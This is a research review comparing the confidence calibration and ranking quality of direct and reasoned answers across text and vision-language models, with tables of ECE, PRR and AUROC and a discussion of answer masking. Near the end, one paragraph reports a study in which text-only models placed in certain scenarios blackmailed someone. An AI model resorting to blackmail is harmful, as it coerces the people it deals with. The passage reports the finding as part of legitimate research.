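Fu and colleagues emphasise that confidence rose more on wrong answers than on right ones. But right answers started with higher probabilities and so had less room to rise, since an answer at 0.90 can't rise by more than 0.10. The larger rise on wrong answers therefore doesn't imply that reasoning makes a model worse at telling the two apart.

For example, suppose that right answers start at a probability of 0.90 and wrong ones at 0.60, and that reasoning adds 2 to the log-odds of every answer. The right answers rise by 0.085 to 0.985, and the wrong ones rise by 0.317, almost four times as much, to 0.917. Every right answer still ranks above every wrong one, so AUROC doesn't change, and a single temperature or offset could undo much of the harm to calibration.

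The set of wrong answers also changes between prompts, and Fu and colleagues appear to average over the questions the model got wrong for each one. If reasoning mainly corrects answers the model was unsure about, the remaining errors will have a higher average probability even if no individual probability has changed.

The larger rise on wrong answers matters to anyone who uses a fixed threshold. In the invented example, a cut-off of 0.9 rejects the wrong answers before reasoning and accepts them afterwards. But determining whether reasoning destroys information about correctness requires a measure of ranking quality, which Fu and colleagues do not report.

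They describe two contrasting responses. In one, the model had to find the option that is not a symptom of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction. Its trace called all four options symptoms, but the model still chose the right one, with a probability about 10 percentage points higher than in its direct answer. Implicit answer conditioning doesn't easily explain that rise, because the trace didn't support the answer. In the other, a coherent but mistaken trace about a moral question led to a wrong answer with a probability of 94%, compared with 99% or more after correct reasoning. The probability after a trace can therefore still carry some information, though one example doesn't show how often it does.

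All seven models date from 2024 or earlier, and none was trained to reason. They wrote traces only because they were prompted to. A reasoning model might express doubt in its trace more often, or might have learned in training when its conclusions are unreliable.

### The same comparison in reasoning models

Many newer models are hybrids that can answer either directly or after a reasoning trace, depending on how the prompt is formatted. They allow a cleaner comparison than two sibling models because both modes use the same weights.

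Ding, Yang and Liu (2026), in *ThinkJev*, tested four hybrid Qwen models with 4 to 27 billion parameters. The 8,359 test questions had fixed answer options and ranged from sorting customer requests to graduate-level science and multi-step arithmetic. For the direct answer, they closed the thinking block while it was still empty and read the probabilities of the option letters. For the reasoned answer, they let the model write up to 4,096 tokens and then read the probabilities of the same letters at the same position.

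Accuracy for Qwen3.5-27B rose from 62.2% to 82.7%. Ding and colleagues also fitted a temperature to each reading on separate questions with known answers. A temperature of 1 means the probabilities needed no correction, and a higher value means the raw logits were too extreme. The temperature for Qwen3.5-27B rose from 1.61 with an empty trace to 4.07 after the full trace. It rose from 1.61 to 3.78 for Qwen3.5-4B, and from 1.68 to 5.31 for the newer Qwen3.8-27B.

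With two options, an answer-logit difference of 10 corresponds to a raw probability of 0.99995 in either mode. After correction, it corresponds to 0.998 for a direct answer from Qwen3.5-27B but only 0.92 for a reasoned one. Reasoning thus raised accuracy by 20 points, but raised raw confidence by more than that gain justified. This extends the main finding of Fu and colleagues to models that were trained to reason, on tasks where reasoning helps a lot.

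Correcting with a separate temperature for each amount of thinking worked fairly well. Qwen3.5-27B's ECE stayed between 0.017 and 0.036, while Qwen3.8-27B's was somewhat higher, at 0.058 after the full trace. But a model can have a low ECE and still rank its answers poorly by confidence. For direct answers, Ding and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.80 after averaging over different orders of the options, but they give no such figure for reasoned answers.

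That averaging was needed because direct answers depended on the order of the options. For 37.5% of the questions, Qwen3.5-27B's top choice changed under at least one reordering. The probability of a direct answer therefore partly reflects a preference for certain positions in the list, so it isn't a clean measure of what the model knows before it reasons.

A medical study found far larger changes in ECE, but its two modes are much harder to compare. Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, revealed 1,050 patient cases one observation at a time. After each observation, the model could wait for more or choose one of ten diagnoses, which ended the case. Feng and colleagues read the probabilities of all ten diagnoses at every turn, even when the model chose to wait. With thinking on, ECE rose in all seven models, for instance from 0.55 to 0.88 in Qwen3-32B.

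Thinking also made the models answer much earlier. Qwen3-32B gave its diagnosis before the evidence was sufficient in 35.3% of cases without thinking and 99.6% with it, and its accuracy fell from 59.2% to 13.9%. The two ECE figures therefore come from different stages of the cases, and much of the rise in ECE may be due to the model having seen so little evidence.

The size of the probabilities is still informative, because it shows that extreme saturation is common after a reasoning trace but not inevitable. With thinking on, the top diagnosis led by an average of more than 99 percentage points in the six Qwen models, despite the thin evidence. In DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it led by an average of only 36 points, and ECE rose slightly, from 0.37 to 0.40.

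Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, add some support from mathematics. In five models, including two trained to reason, they found that the probabilities of the final answer tokens were particularly overconfident. Averaging token probabilities over the whole response, including the trace, gave a lower ECE for every combination of model and dataset, although some of the differences were within the margin of error. Because both scores come from the same reasoned responses, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

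### What happens to ranking

Higher confidence is hardest to correct if it makes the scores of right and wrong answers overlap, because rescaling that preserves the order of the scores cannot separate them again. For text-only models, there is less evidence on this than on calibration, and it is less consistent.

Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*, studied two yes/no tasks: deciding whether a text is unsafe and whether an answer is faithful to a source document. They tested ordinary models prompted to reason and three reasoning models, whose thinking they switched off for the direct answers by inserting an empty thinking block. They scored each case by the probability the model gave the label "unsafe" or "unfaithful", either immediately or after its reasoning.

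They focused on the share of unsafe texts a system catches when it may flag no more than 1% of safe ones. For the reasoning model QwQ-32B, this share averaged 30.6% without thinking and 16.8% with it, and it fell on all nine safety datasets. (These figures come from a prompt that also asked the model to state its confidence, a signal covered in a later section.)

Reasoning can reduce the share of unsafe texts caught under a strict limit on false alarms, because the threshold then depends almost entirely on the most confident errors. With 1,000 safe texts and a 1% limit, the threshold has to be high enough that at most 10 of them exceed it. If reasoning pushes the scores of 50 safe texts above 0.99, the threshold must be even higher, and many unsafe texts then fall below it. In a version of Llama-3-8B fine-tuned for safety classification, most scores after reasoning were below 0.1 or above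 0.9, while direct scores were more often between 0.3 and 0.7. At the 1% limit, the model caught 40.0% of unsafe texts without reasoning and 13.8% with it.

Reasoning can reduce detection at the 1% limit without making the overall ranking worse. Qwen2.5-32B, an ordinary model, caught 36.1% of unsafe texts at that limit when it answered directly and 24.1% when it reasoned. Its average AUROC was practically the same (0.879 and 0.882). With reasoning, AUROC was about 0.02 lower in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, and 0.07 lower in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. AUROC here measures how well the score separates unsafe texts from safe ones, which is not quite the same as separating right answers from wrong ones.

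CovidQA, one of the faithfulness datasets, was a clear exception. Thinking raised QwQ-32B's result there at the 1% limit from 26.6% to 70.6%. The model made few false alarms on this dataset to begin with, so few confident errors pushed the threshold up. Averaging the direct and reasoned scores gave 79.2%, better than either alone, which suggests that the direct probability holds information the reasoned one lacks.

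Chegini and colleagues also tracked the probability of "unsafe" through the trace. In cases that ended as false alarms, it rose steadily, in one case from 9% to 99%. They take this as evidence that reasoning inflates confidence in errors. But they selected these cases because the model ended up on the wrong label, so the probability would be expected to rise even if the model updated its beliefs rationally.

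A broader comparison found a substantial loss of ranking quality. In *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) tested more than 50 models on tasks with long answers that can be checked exactly, such as multiplying matrices and predicting a program's output. They scored each part of the final answer separately and left the trace out of the confidence score. To measure the effect of reasoning, they compared instruction-tuned models with reasoning versions of the same architecture and size, and prompted the instruction-tuned models to reason.

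In the reasoning versions, the share of correct parts was 78.2% higher than in the models without reasoning and ECE improved by 60.8%, but AUROC was 23.3% lower, a drop that would take an AUROC of 0.80 down to 0.61. Prompting alone improved accuracy modestly and worsened ranking slightly, and both changes were much larger in the reasoning versions.

The improvement in ECE is compatible with Fu and colleagues' results. Amit and colleagues found that the gain in accuracy statistically accounted for the better calibration, with no significant remaining effect of reasoning (p = 0.567). GPT-4o showed the same pattern on a smaller scale. Amit and colleagues also rescaled the scores before computing ECE, which would hide much of the raw overconfidence that Ding and colleagues measured.

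The fall in AUROC is harder to dismiss, though it could partly reflect a change in which errors remain. The reasoning versions also have different weights, so the extra training may have caused some of the drop. And unlike a single-letter answer, a long answer has parts that each depend on the parts before them. Welch and colleagues avoid this last problem by measuring ranking on short answers to questions about images.

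## Direct and reasoned answers compared in vision-language models

Text-only studies differ on how much ranking quality answer probabilities lose when a model reasons first. The evidence is more direct for questions about images, because Welch and colleagues measured ranking quality for direct answers, prompted reasoning and a model trained to reason.

The prompted comparison covered four instruction-tuned models, Gemma3-4B, InternVL3-9B, Qwen3-VL-8B and Qwen3-VL-32B, where the number before "B" is the parameter count in billions. Each model answered questions from Oxford-IIIT Pet, OK-VQA, MMMU-Pro-Vision and MathVista. In Oxford-IIIT Pet, the task is to name the breed of a cat or dog in a photograph. OK-VQA questions require outside knowledge, such as what sort of vehicle uses the object shown, and take a free-form answer of one or two words. MMMU-Pro-Vision has college-level exam questions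 printed inside the image, with one-token answers. The reasoning prompt included instructions to think step by step and to describe briefly the cues the model would use. Another comparison was between the direct answers of Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct and the reasoned answers of Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking.

### Accuracy and ranking quality

The first table gives accuracy in per cent, with the direct result before the arrow and the reasoned result after it.

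| Model | Pets | OK-VQA | MMMU-Pro-Vision | MathVista |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-4B | 65.2 → 70.4 | 38.8 → 35.4 | 19.0 → 18.9 | 34.7 → 41.9 |
| InternVL3-9B | 63.1 → 65.5 | 54.3 → 43.0 | 28.9 → 29.8 | 63.7 → 62.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 79.3 → 76.2 | 55.9 → 52.1 | 38.1 → 46.0 | 63.6 → 70.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 82.2 → 86.4 | 57.9 → 51.8 | 42.9 → 56.7 | 70.9 → 80.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, Instruct → Thinking | 79.3 → 77.2 | 55.9 → 56.0 | 38.1 → 56.6 | 63.6 → 80.3 |

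The second gives the prediction rejection ratio (PRR) of the sequence probability, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 a random one.

| Model | Pets | OK-VQA | MMMU-Pro-Vision | MathVista |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-4B | 0.498 → 0.200 | 0.333 → 0.244 | 0.118 → 0.036 | 0.317 → 0.202 |
| InternVL3-9B | 0.624 → 0.078 | 0.682 → 0.539 | 0.425 → 0.143 | 0.747 → 0.153 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.710 → 0.231 | 0.525 → 0.241 | 0.450 → 0.123 | 0.432 → 0.219 |
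| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.644 → 0.010 | 0.536 → 0.394 | 0.521 → 0.124 | 0.627 → 0.338 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, Instruct → Thinking | 0.710 → 0.120 | 0.525 → 0.110 | 0.450 → 0.357 | 0.432 → 0.011 |

PRR fell in every comparison. It also fell in all 20 comparisons for perplexity and mean token entropy, the other two scores computed from the answer's tokens.

Prompted reasoning had a much less consistent effect on accuracy, raising it in nine of the 16 comparisons and lowering it in seven, including all four on OK-VQA. *When to Think and When to Look*, which compared ten InternVL3.5 and Qwen3-VL variants on a related exam benchmark, likewise found that long reasoning chains often went wrong by ignoring the image and did worse than the same models in instruct mode. Higher accuracy therefore doesn't fully explain the loss of ranking quality. The clearest example is InternVL3-9B on MathVista, where accuracy barely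 changed, from 63.7% to 62.6%, while PRR fell from 0.747 to 0.153.

Averaged over the four benchmarks, the PRR of direct answers ranged from 0.32 for Gemma to 0.62 for InternVL. After prompted reasoning, all four models averaged between 0.17 and 0.23, so PRR fell most for the models whose direct-answer probabilities had been most informative.

The loss was largest on the pet photographs, where PRR fell by an average of 0.49, compared with 0.30 on MathVista, 0.27 on MMMU-Pro-Vision and 0.16 on OK-VQA. Naming a breed mostly requires recognition, and the traces are short. Qwen3-VL-32B wrote an average of only 61 tokens about each animal, yet its PRR fell from 0.644 to 0.010. Implicit answer conditioning is a plausible reason. A direct answer can split its probability between two similar breeds, but the split disappears once a trace has named one of them.

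Prompting Qwen3-VL-8B to reason lowered its PRR by an average of 0.33, and switching to the Thinking model lowered it by 0.38, so most of the loss occurred without any change of weights. By contrast, in the long-answer text tasks of Amit and colleagues, prompting worsened ranking only slightly, and most of the decline came from using the reasoning versions of the models.

### Why a risk-coverage score can improve anyway

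On MathVista, the area under the generalised risk-coverage curve (AUGRC, where lower is better) for Qwen3-VL-8B fell from 0.143 to 0.126 with prompted reasoning and to 0.104 in the Thinking model. By this measure alone, reasoning appeared to improve selective answering.

A score that ranks answers at random has an AUROC of 0.5, so the formula given earlier puts its baseline AUGRC at half the error rate. Welch and colleagues don't report AUROC, but the same formula can be solved for it.

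| Setting on MathVista | Accuracy | PRR | AUGRC | AUGRC of a random score | AUROC implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 63.6% | 0.432 | 0.143 | 0.182 | 0.67 |
| Prompted reasoning | 70.4% | 0.219 | 0.126 | 0.148 | 0.61 |
| Thinking model | 80.3% | 0.011 | 0.104 | 0.099 | 0.47 |

As accuracy rises, the random baseline falls faster than the model's AUGRC. The probabilities of direct answers beat the baseline comfortably. The Thinking model's answer probability does slightly worse than the baseline, so rejecting its answers at random would have worked about as well as rejecting the least probable ones. All of the improvement in AUGRC came from the model making fewer errors. If its AUROC had stayed at 0.67, the AUGRC would have been 0.072.

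The Thinking model may still be the better one to deploy. But with its accuracy at 80%, a user could not use the answer probability to reduce the error rate to, say, 10%.

AUGRC also got worse on the pet photographs, although accuracy changed little. For Qwen3-VL-8B, AUGRC roughly doubled, from 0.056 to 0.110, under either kind of reasoning.

### Calibration

Expected calibration error (ECE) for the sequence probability rose in 13 of the 16 prompted comparisons. The last row again compares the Instruct model's direct answers with the Thinking model's reasoned ones.

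| Model | Pets | OK-VQA | MMMU-Pro-Vision | MathVista |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-4B | 0.301 → 0.161 | 0.349 → 0.410 | 0.581 → 0.682 | 0.397 → 0.513 |
| InternVL3-9B | 0.090 → 0.241 | 0.061 → 0.194 | 0.168 → 0.468 | 0.047 → 0.200 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.061 → 0.170 | 0.199 → 0.270 | 0.485 → 0.525 | 0.214 → 0.224 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.150 → 0.136 | 0.213 → 0.358 | 0.431 → 0.410 | 0.174 → 0.182 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, Instruct → Thinking | 0.061 → 0.228 | 0.199 → 0.341 | 0.485 → 0.433 | 0.214 → 0.189 |

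InternVL3-9B was well calibrated on MathVista when it answered directly (ECE 0.047) but badly calibrated when it reasoned first (ECE 0.200). Its accuracy hardly changed, so the difference has to come from the probabilities.

The main exception is Gemma on the pet photographs. Its ECE fell by 0.14, more than its five-point gain in accuracy alone would explain, so its confidence probably dropped. Reasoning brought Gemma's probabilities closer to its actual accuracy on average, but made them less useful for picking out its mistakes, as its PRR fell from 0.498 to 0.200.

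The 32B model's ECE changed by about 0.02 or less on three of the four benchmarks. On the pets, ECE improved slightly with reasoning, but the AUROC implied by the model's AUGRC fell from 0.79 to 0.43, slightly worse than guessing, so its probabilities lost nearly all their information about which answers were correct. After reasoning, the model was wrong 13.6% of the time and had an ECE of 0.136, the same as if it had given every answer a probability of 1. Its direct answers were already overconfident, so ECE had little room to get worse, and a gain in accuracy offset any increase.

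The Thinking model shows the same pattern, with an ECE almost equal to its error rate. On the pets, its error rate was 22.8% and its ECE 0.228. On MMMU-Pro-Vision, its error rate was 43.4% and its ECE 0.433. This ECE was lower than the Instruct model's 0.485 only because the Thinking model answered many more questions correctly.

### Saturated but still informative

On MMMU-Pro-Vision, however, the Thinking model's crowded probabilities still ranked its answers fairly well. PRR fell from 0.450 to 0.357, but the implied AUROC hardly changed (0.69 to 0.68). Like the crowded score in the ten-answer table, this result shows that saturated scores can still rank answers usefully.

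It isn't clear why the Thinking model's PRR didn't show the same drop on this benchmark. The questions are hard, and traces on hard questions may more often end in doubt, but the prompted 8B and 32B models' PRR fell to about 0.12 on the same questions. The Thinking model's traces were much longer, averaging 1,879 tokens against 186 for the prompted 8B model, so they may have expressed doubt in a form that still affected the answer, but the comparison doesn't test this.

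Part of the loss in the two prompted Qwen models may be an artefact of the score. Answers on MMMU-Pro-Vision are one token long, so sequence probability and token entropy come from the same distribution and would normally rank answers in much the same order. In Qwen3-VL-8B, however, the PRR of sequence probability fell from 0.450 to 0.123, while that of entropy fell only from 0.479 to 0.376. In the 32B model, sequence probability ended at 0.124 and entropy at 0.303. The likely cause is rounding, because at limited precision many probabilities just below 1 are stored as exactly 1 and tie. Entropy also depends on the small probabilities of the other tokens, which can differ even when the top probability has been rounded to 1. It is therefore safer to keep log-probabilities or logits at high precision when answer probabilities are close to 1. This wouldn't recover the loss on pets or MathVista,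 where entropy did no better than sequence probability.

Averaging the log-probabilities of several sampled runs didn't help much either. On MathVista, the PRR of that average was 0.440 for direct answers, 0.279 after prompted reasoning and 0.036 for the Thinking model. MMMU-Pro-Vision was again the exception, where the PRR rose from 0.447 to 0.556 in the Thinking model.

### What has to happen for ranking to fall

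Welch and colleagues sorted MathVista questions into four groups by whether the direct and reasoned answers were right or wrong. Scores based on the answer's tokens tended to rise with reasoning in every group, including questions the model got wrong both times and those it got wrong only after reasoning. Welch and colleagues say this rise, which they describe as unrelated to correctness, makes the scores less useful as confidence signals.

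An equal rise in the log-odds of every answer would leave the ranking unchanged, so this explanation also requires the rise to vary between questions, for reasons that have little to do with whether the answer is right. Suppose direct answers have log-odds of 2 when they are right and 1 when they are wrong, and reasoning adds anything from 3 to 9 depending on how firmly the trace states its conclusion. The original gap of 1 is then small compared with the variation caused by wording, and many wrong answers rank above right ones. Welch and colleagues support this account by removing mentions of the answer from traces, a test described in the next section.

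### Answer entropy on yes/no questions

Singal used a much simpler task, yes/no questions about objects in photographs. The questions come from the adversarial version of the POPE benchmark, where the absent objects are ones that might be expected in the scene. Four models each answered the same 1,000 questions, half of them about objects that were present. Singal then tested whether answer entropy was higher for false "yes" answers than for true ones.

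| Model | Share of questions with a trace | No usable answer | False "yes" answers | AUROC of answer entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 0% | 0% | 51 | 0.899 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 100% | 22% | 34 | 0.492 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 99% | 1% | 35 | 0.716 |
| InternVL3-8B | 50% | 1% | 40 | 0.675 |

The drop from 0.899 to 0.492 is the largest in this literature, and it occurs on one of the easiest tasks for a vision-language model.

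Singal had to restrict the comparison to "yes" answers because Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking was more confident when it said "yes" than when it said "no", whether or not it was right. For example, suppose half the answers are "yes", and every "yes" has an entropy of 0.1 and every "no" an entropy of 0.3. Entropy then can't distinguish correct "yes" answers from incorrect ones. But a false detection is always a "yes", so it ties with half of the other answers and has lower entropy than the rest. This gives an AUROC of 0.25 for identifying false detections, as if low entropy were a sign of error. The measured AUROC was 0.392 without the restriction and 0.492 with it. The restricted figure is more meaningful, though it covers only one kind of mistake. For detecting any wrong answer, including missed objects, the AUROC was 0.554.

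The estimates are imprecise because each model made only 34 to 51 false detections. Under the usual approximation for the standard error of an AUROC, the 95% interval is about 0.39 to 0.59 for the Thinking model and 0.84 to 0.96 for the Instruct model, so the gap between them is much too large to be chance. The comparison within InternVL3-8B is less certain. This model wrote a trace for only half the questions, and its AUROC on those was 0.602, based on 17 false detections, so the true value could lie between about 0.46 and 0.75. The questions with and without a trace also aren't comparable, because the model's own behavior determined which questions had one.

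The unanswered questions may matter more than the small numbers. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking gave no usable answer to 31.4% of the questions about absent objects, the only ones that can produce a false "yes", and to 12.8% of the others. The Instruct model answered everything. Some questions to which the Thinking model would have given a hesitant, false "yes" probably went unanswered, and entropy would have caught those errors. GLM and InternVL3 answered nearly every question and kept a moderate signal. Part of the collapse in the Qwen model may therefore come from doubtful cases ending without an answer, as well as from doubt being hidden by the trace in the answers it did give. Rerunning the Instruct model's analysis on only the questions that the Thinking model answered would show how much of the collapse is due to the missing answers.

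The collapse didn't occur on HallusionBench, a harder benchmark that uses visual illusions, edited images and charts. The AUROC within "yes" answers there was 0.662 for the Thinking model and 0.627 for the Instruct model. Singal suggests that the model commits less fully to an answer in its reasoning traces when questions are difficult. Reasoning may also have had less information to remove, since the direct answers were much less informative here than on POPE.

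Singal also pools the two benchmarks and gets an AUROC of 0.432 for the Thinking model, with a confidence interval entirely below chance. This is lower than the AUROC on either benchmark alone, which can happen only because pooling compares false detections on one benchmark with true detections on the other. The pooled result reflects a difference in typical entropy between the two kinds of question, so it is not further evidence against answer entropy.

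In a small test on 300 questions from VQAv2, a general set of questions about photographs, the AUROC was 0.668 for yes/no answers, 0.682 for numbers and 0.467 for free-form answers. Singal had no direct answers to compare these with.

Raghu and Pandev (2026), in *Don't Blink*, found similar instability in three reasoning models: the 2B and 8B versions of Qwen3-VL-Thinking, and GLM-4.6V-Flash, a later model from the GLM family. They averaged entropy over everything each model wrote after its reasoning trace, on 300 questions each from MathVista, HallusionBench and MMMU-Pro. They reported a significant effect in what they call the conventional direction for only one of the nine combinations of model and benchmark, GLM on HallusionBench. The other effects were mostly weak or reversed. Their definitions of the conventional direction contradict each other, so the sign of the one clear effect is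 uncertain. It is safer to conclude that the relationship between answer entropy and error varied with the model and the task. They didn't test direct answers, so their results can't show whether reasoning caused this variation.

### Turning thinking up and down on a rating task

Three other models, two of them commercial, allow a comparison with the same weights in both modes. Licht (2026), in *Computational emotion analysis with multimodal LLMs*, asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and the open-weight Qwen3-Omni-Thinking to watch short clips of actors speaking and rate the intensity of the emotion from 1 to 5. The models ran with their usual thinking and again without it. Gemini 3's thinking can't be switched off completely, so it used the "minimal" setting instead. Confidence was the most likely rating's share of the total probability on valid ratings.

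Confidence was typically at or very close to 1 in all three models with thinking on, and more spread out with minimal or no thinking. Saturation after a reasoning trace therefore isn't limited to small open models or to questions with a single right answer.

This task has no right or wrong answers, so Licht compared the models' scores with the average ratings of ten human coders. Each model's score was the average of the possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities, so a model that puts 0.6 on "3" and 0.4 on "4" scores the clip at 3.4. Thinking lowered the correlation with the human averages in seven of nine set-ups, which varied the model and the number of worked examples in the prompt. Qwen3-Omni-Thinking's best correlation, 0.715, came without thinking and with five examples. With thinking, the correlation fell to 0.636 and the typical error rose from 0.134 to 0.215 of the scale.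 When a clip falls between "3" and "4", the spread of probability is part of the answer, and it is lost when the reasoning trace settles on one number.

On recordings of parliamentary debates, thinking had mixed effects. With five examples, it raised the correlation from 0.362 to 0.456 for Gemini 3 Flash Preview and lowered it from 0.430 to 0.386 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. All the models did much worse here than on the actors, so their probabilities were less useful with or without thinking.

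The two modes also differed in temperature. Licht used a temperature of 1 with thinking, because a temperature of 0 would have harmed the reasoning traces, and took the most likely token at each step without thinking. The higher temperature probably doesn't explain why the distributions with thinking were sharper, since it would have made them flatter. Gemini also returns only the 19 most likely tokens at each step, and Licht gave any missing rating a probability of 0, which slightly overstates confidence when a rating is very improbable.

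### What else differs between the settings

Instruct and Thinking models differ in their training as well as in whether they produce a reasoning trace. *Does Reasoning Improve Seeing?* found that a linear classifier could predict whether reasoning would help on a question more easily from the internal activations of Thinking models than from those of Instruct models, in both the InternVL and Qwen3-VL families. This suggests that the two kinds of model represent the same question differently, and the Thinking model's direct answers might not have matched the Instruct model's. Neither Welch and colleagues nor Singal reports direct answers from Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, so the trace alone may not explain the further drop in PRR on MathVista, from 0.219 with prompting to 0.011.

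Decoding settings can also matter a lot. In *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal LLMs*, Seifi, Dorovatas and colleagues (2026) tested twelve open-weight models but did not compare reasoning with direct answers. On short answers, the highest token entropy had an average AUROC of 0.62 when they measured it at the temperature used to generate the answer, 0.1, and 0.75 when they measured it in a second run at a temperature of 1. Some of that gain may come from the second run itself, which can produce a different answer. Still, the 0.13 gap is twice the fall in AUROC implied for prompted reasoning on MathVista.

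Welch and colleagues used the same settings for each model with and without the reasoning prompt. The two Qwen3-VL-8B models both ran at temperature 1, but the rules for discarding unlikely tokens were somewhat stricter for the Thinking model. The settings for the Qwen models also included a presence penalty, which subtracts a fixed amount from the logit of any token that has already appeared in the output. When there is a reasoning trace, the answer has often already appeared in it. If the recorded probabilities include the penalty, it would have lowered the probability of such answers, so the true rise in confidence may be larger than the measured one. The penalty could also have added noise to the ranking, since it applies only to answers that appear in the trace.

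Answer length is a smaller concern. In three of the four benchmarks, Qwen3-VL-8B's answers averaged between one and just over two tokens in every setting. On the fourth, pet breeds, the Instruct model's answers averaged 3.8 tokens with or without reasoning, and the Thinking model's averaged 1.8. Prompting the Instruct model to reason lowered its PRR on pet breeds from 0.710 to 0.231 without changing the average answer length, so length can't be the main cause of that drop.

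### Larger and newer models

Singal tested only models of 8 or 9 billion parameters, and the largest model Welch and colleagues tested has 32 billion. Within that range, a larger model did not rank its reasoned answers much better. Qwen3-VL-32B had an average PRR of 0.22 on these answers, against 0.20 for Qwen3-VL-8B, although it was more accurate on three of the four benchmarks and within half a point on the other.

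Seifi and colleagues tested models of up to 72 billion parameters, but only on ordinary answers. Averaged over three confidence scores and all benchmarks, AUROC ranged from 0.67 to 0.75 across their twelve models, and the choice of model made less difference than the choice of score. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (Byun, Corbeil and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models of up to 38 billion parameters on questions about medical images. Average confidence exceeded accuracy by 0.30 in Qwen3-VL-2B, 0.34 in the 8B version and 0.30 in the 32B version, and step-by-step prompting made little or no difference to calibration. The study measured confidence by agreement among 20 samples and by asking the models to state it. Its results show that larger models can still be overconfident on image questions, but it didn't test answer probabilities.

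There is even less evidence for closed models. Licht found saturation in two Gemini models but, without correct answers, could not test whether the probabilities rank right answers above wrong ones. Dang and colleagues read the probabilities of option letters from GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini through the API, without access to the weights, but only for direct answers.

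## Experiments that alter the reasoning trace

Welch and colleagues blame implicit answer conditioning, the rise in an answer's probability once the trace points to it, for the loss of ranking quality in vision-language models. This is a causal claim, and it makes predictions that experiments can check:

- Removing the answer from the trace should lower the answer's probability and restore some of the lost ranking quality.
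- The probability should climb as the trace converges, by about as much for wrong answers as for right ones.
- Traces that mention the answer more often should give it a higher probability, even when it is wrong.
- A longer trace should not raise the probability merely by being longer.

Welch and colleagues put the prediction about right and wrong answers into a formula. Let $s$ be the confidence score of the predicted answer $\hat{y}$, and $\Delta s$ the change that the trace $r$ produces:

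$$\Delta s = s(\hat{y} \mid x, r) - s(\hat{y} \mid x), \qquad \mathbb{E}[\Delta s \mid \text{right}] \approx \mathbb{E}[\Delta s \mid \text{wrong}]$$

Such a rise damages the ranking only if it varies a lot between questions. The most valuable test therefore measures ranking directly, and masking is the only test by Welch and colleagues that does.

### Masking the answer

Welch and colleagues took traces that Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct wrote and replaced every exact occurrence of the final answer with a placeholder. They gave the altered trace back to the model and recomputed the probability of the original answer. Accuracy can't change, because the answer stays fixed. As a control, they masked the same number of randomly chosen tokens. They used only questions whose trace contained the answer, which left 3,900 questions from OK-VQA. The table gives the prediction rejection ratio (PRR) for three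 scores.

| Benchmark and score | No reasoning | Trace intact | Answer masked | Random tokens masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OK-VQA, sequence probability | 0.498 | 0.141 | 0.475 | 0.210 |
| OK-VQA, perplexity | 0.469 | 0.075 | 0.436 | 0.146 |
| OK-VQA, token entropy | 0.481 | 0.071 | 0.329 | 0.137 |
| MathVista, sequence probability | 0.522 | 0.115 | 0.200 | −0.032 |
| MathVista, perplexity | 0.513 | 0.100 | 0.184 | −0.050 |
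| MathVista, token entropy | 0.526 | 0.075 | 0.264 | 0.010 |

On OK-VQA, masking the answer in the reasoning trace restored 94% of the ranking quality that sequence probability had lost, while random masking restored 19%. This is the best evidence for implicit answer conditioning because the experiment intervened on the trace, included a control, and changed ranking quality.

The recovery probably happens because the model has to work out the missing word again. With the answer blanked out, a trace might read "the red vehicle with the ladder is a ___", and the model must fill the blank using the picture and the remaining clues. The masked score is then much like the probability of a direct answer given with a few hints.

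The result on MathVista is much weaker. The PRR of sequence probability rose from 0.115 to 0.200, far below the 0.522 for direct answers. Even this increase may overstate the recovery, because the area under the generalised risk-coverage curve (AUGRC) fell only from 0.130 to 0.129. By the formula given earlier, this implies an AUROC of 0.53 both before and after masking, compared with 0.69 for direct answers. The implied AUROC of token entropy improved somewhat more, from 0.51 to 0.58.

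One likely reason is that the answer can still be inferred from the rest of the working. If a trace subtracts 9 from 12, masking the 3 hides very little. Another likely reason is that short numbers often appear elsewhere in the trace. The string "3" might also be an axis label or an intermediate result, so masking it can remove part of the working.

Such damage is serious on MathVista, where random masking lowered PRR by 0.147, but on OK-VQA random masking raised PRR by 0.069. If masking the answer did as much incidental damage as masking random tokens, the benefit of removing the answer would be the difference between the two conditions, which is 0.232 on MathVista, not far below the 0.265 on OK-VQA. But there is no particular reason to think the damage is equal.

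Masking therefore supports only the narrower claim that explicit mentions of the answer account for most of the lost ranking quality when the answer is a word or two naming something in the picture. For mathematical questions, either these mentions account for less of the loss or the test can't isolate their effect. Welch and colleagues argue that reasoning can cause the loss by converging on the answer, even if the trace never states it word for word. That is plausible, but the weak recovery on MathVista is not evidence for it, since recovery would also be weak if something else had caused the loss. A sharper test would be to edit the reasoning so that it points to a different answer, then measure the probability of the original one.

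### Whether masked traces are too strange

Reasoning full of placeholders is rare in training, so some of the effect could come from how unusual the text is. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) call an edit "off-policy" if the model would be unlikely to produce it. They tested text-only models in scenarios that can lead a model to blackmail someone, and inserted sentences meant to discourage this. Handwritten sentences and sentences borrowed from other traces changed the blackmail rate very little. Similar sentences that the model had generated at the insertion point had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated the blackmail.

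Macar and colleagues conclude that artificial edits can understate or distort a trace's causal influence, because the edited text is unfamiliar to the model and because the model goes on to correct it. Unfamiliar text is also a concern with masking, but correction isn't, because the final answer comes straight after the masked trace.

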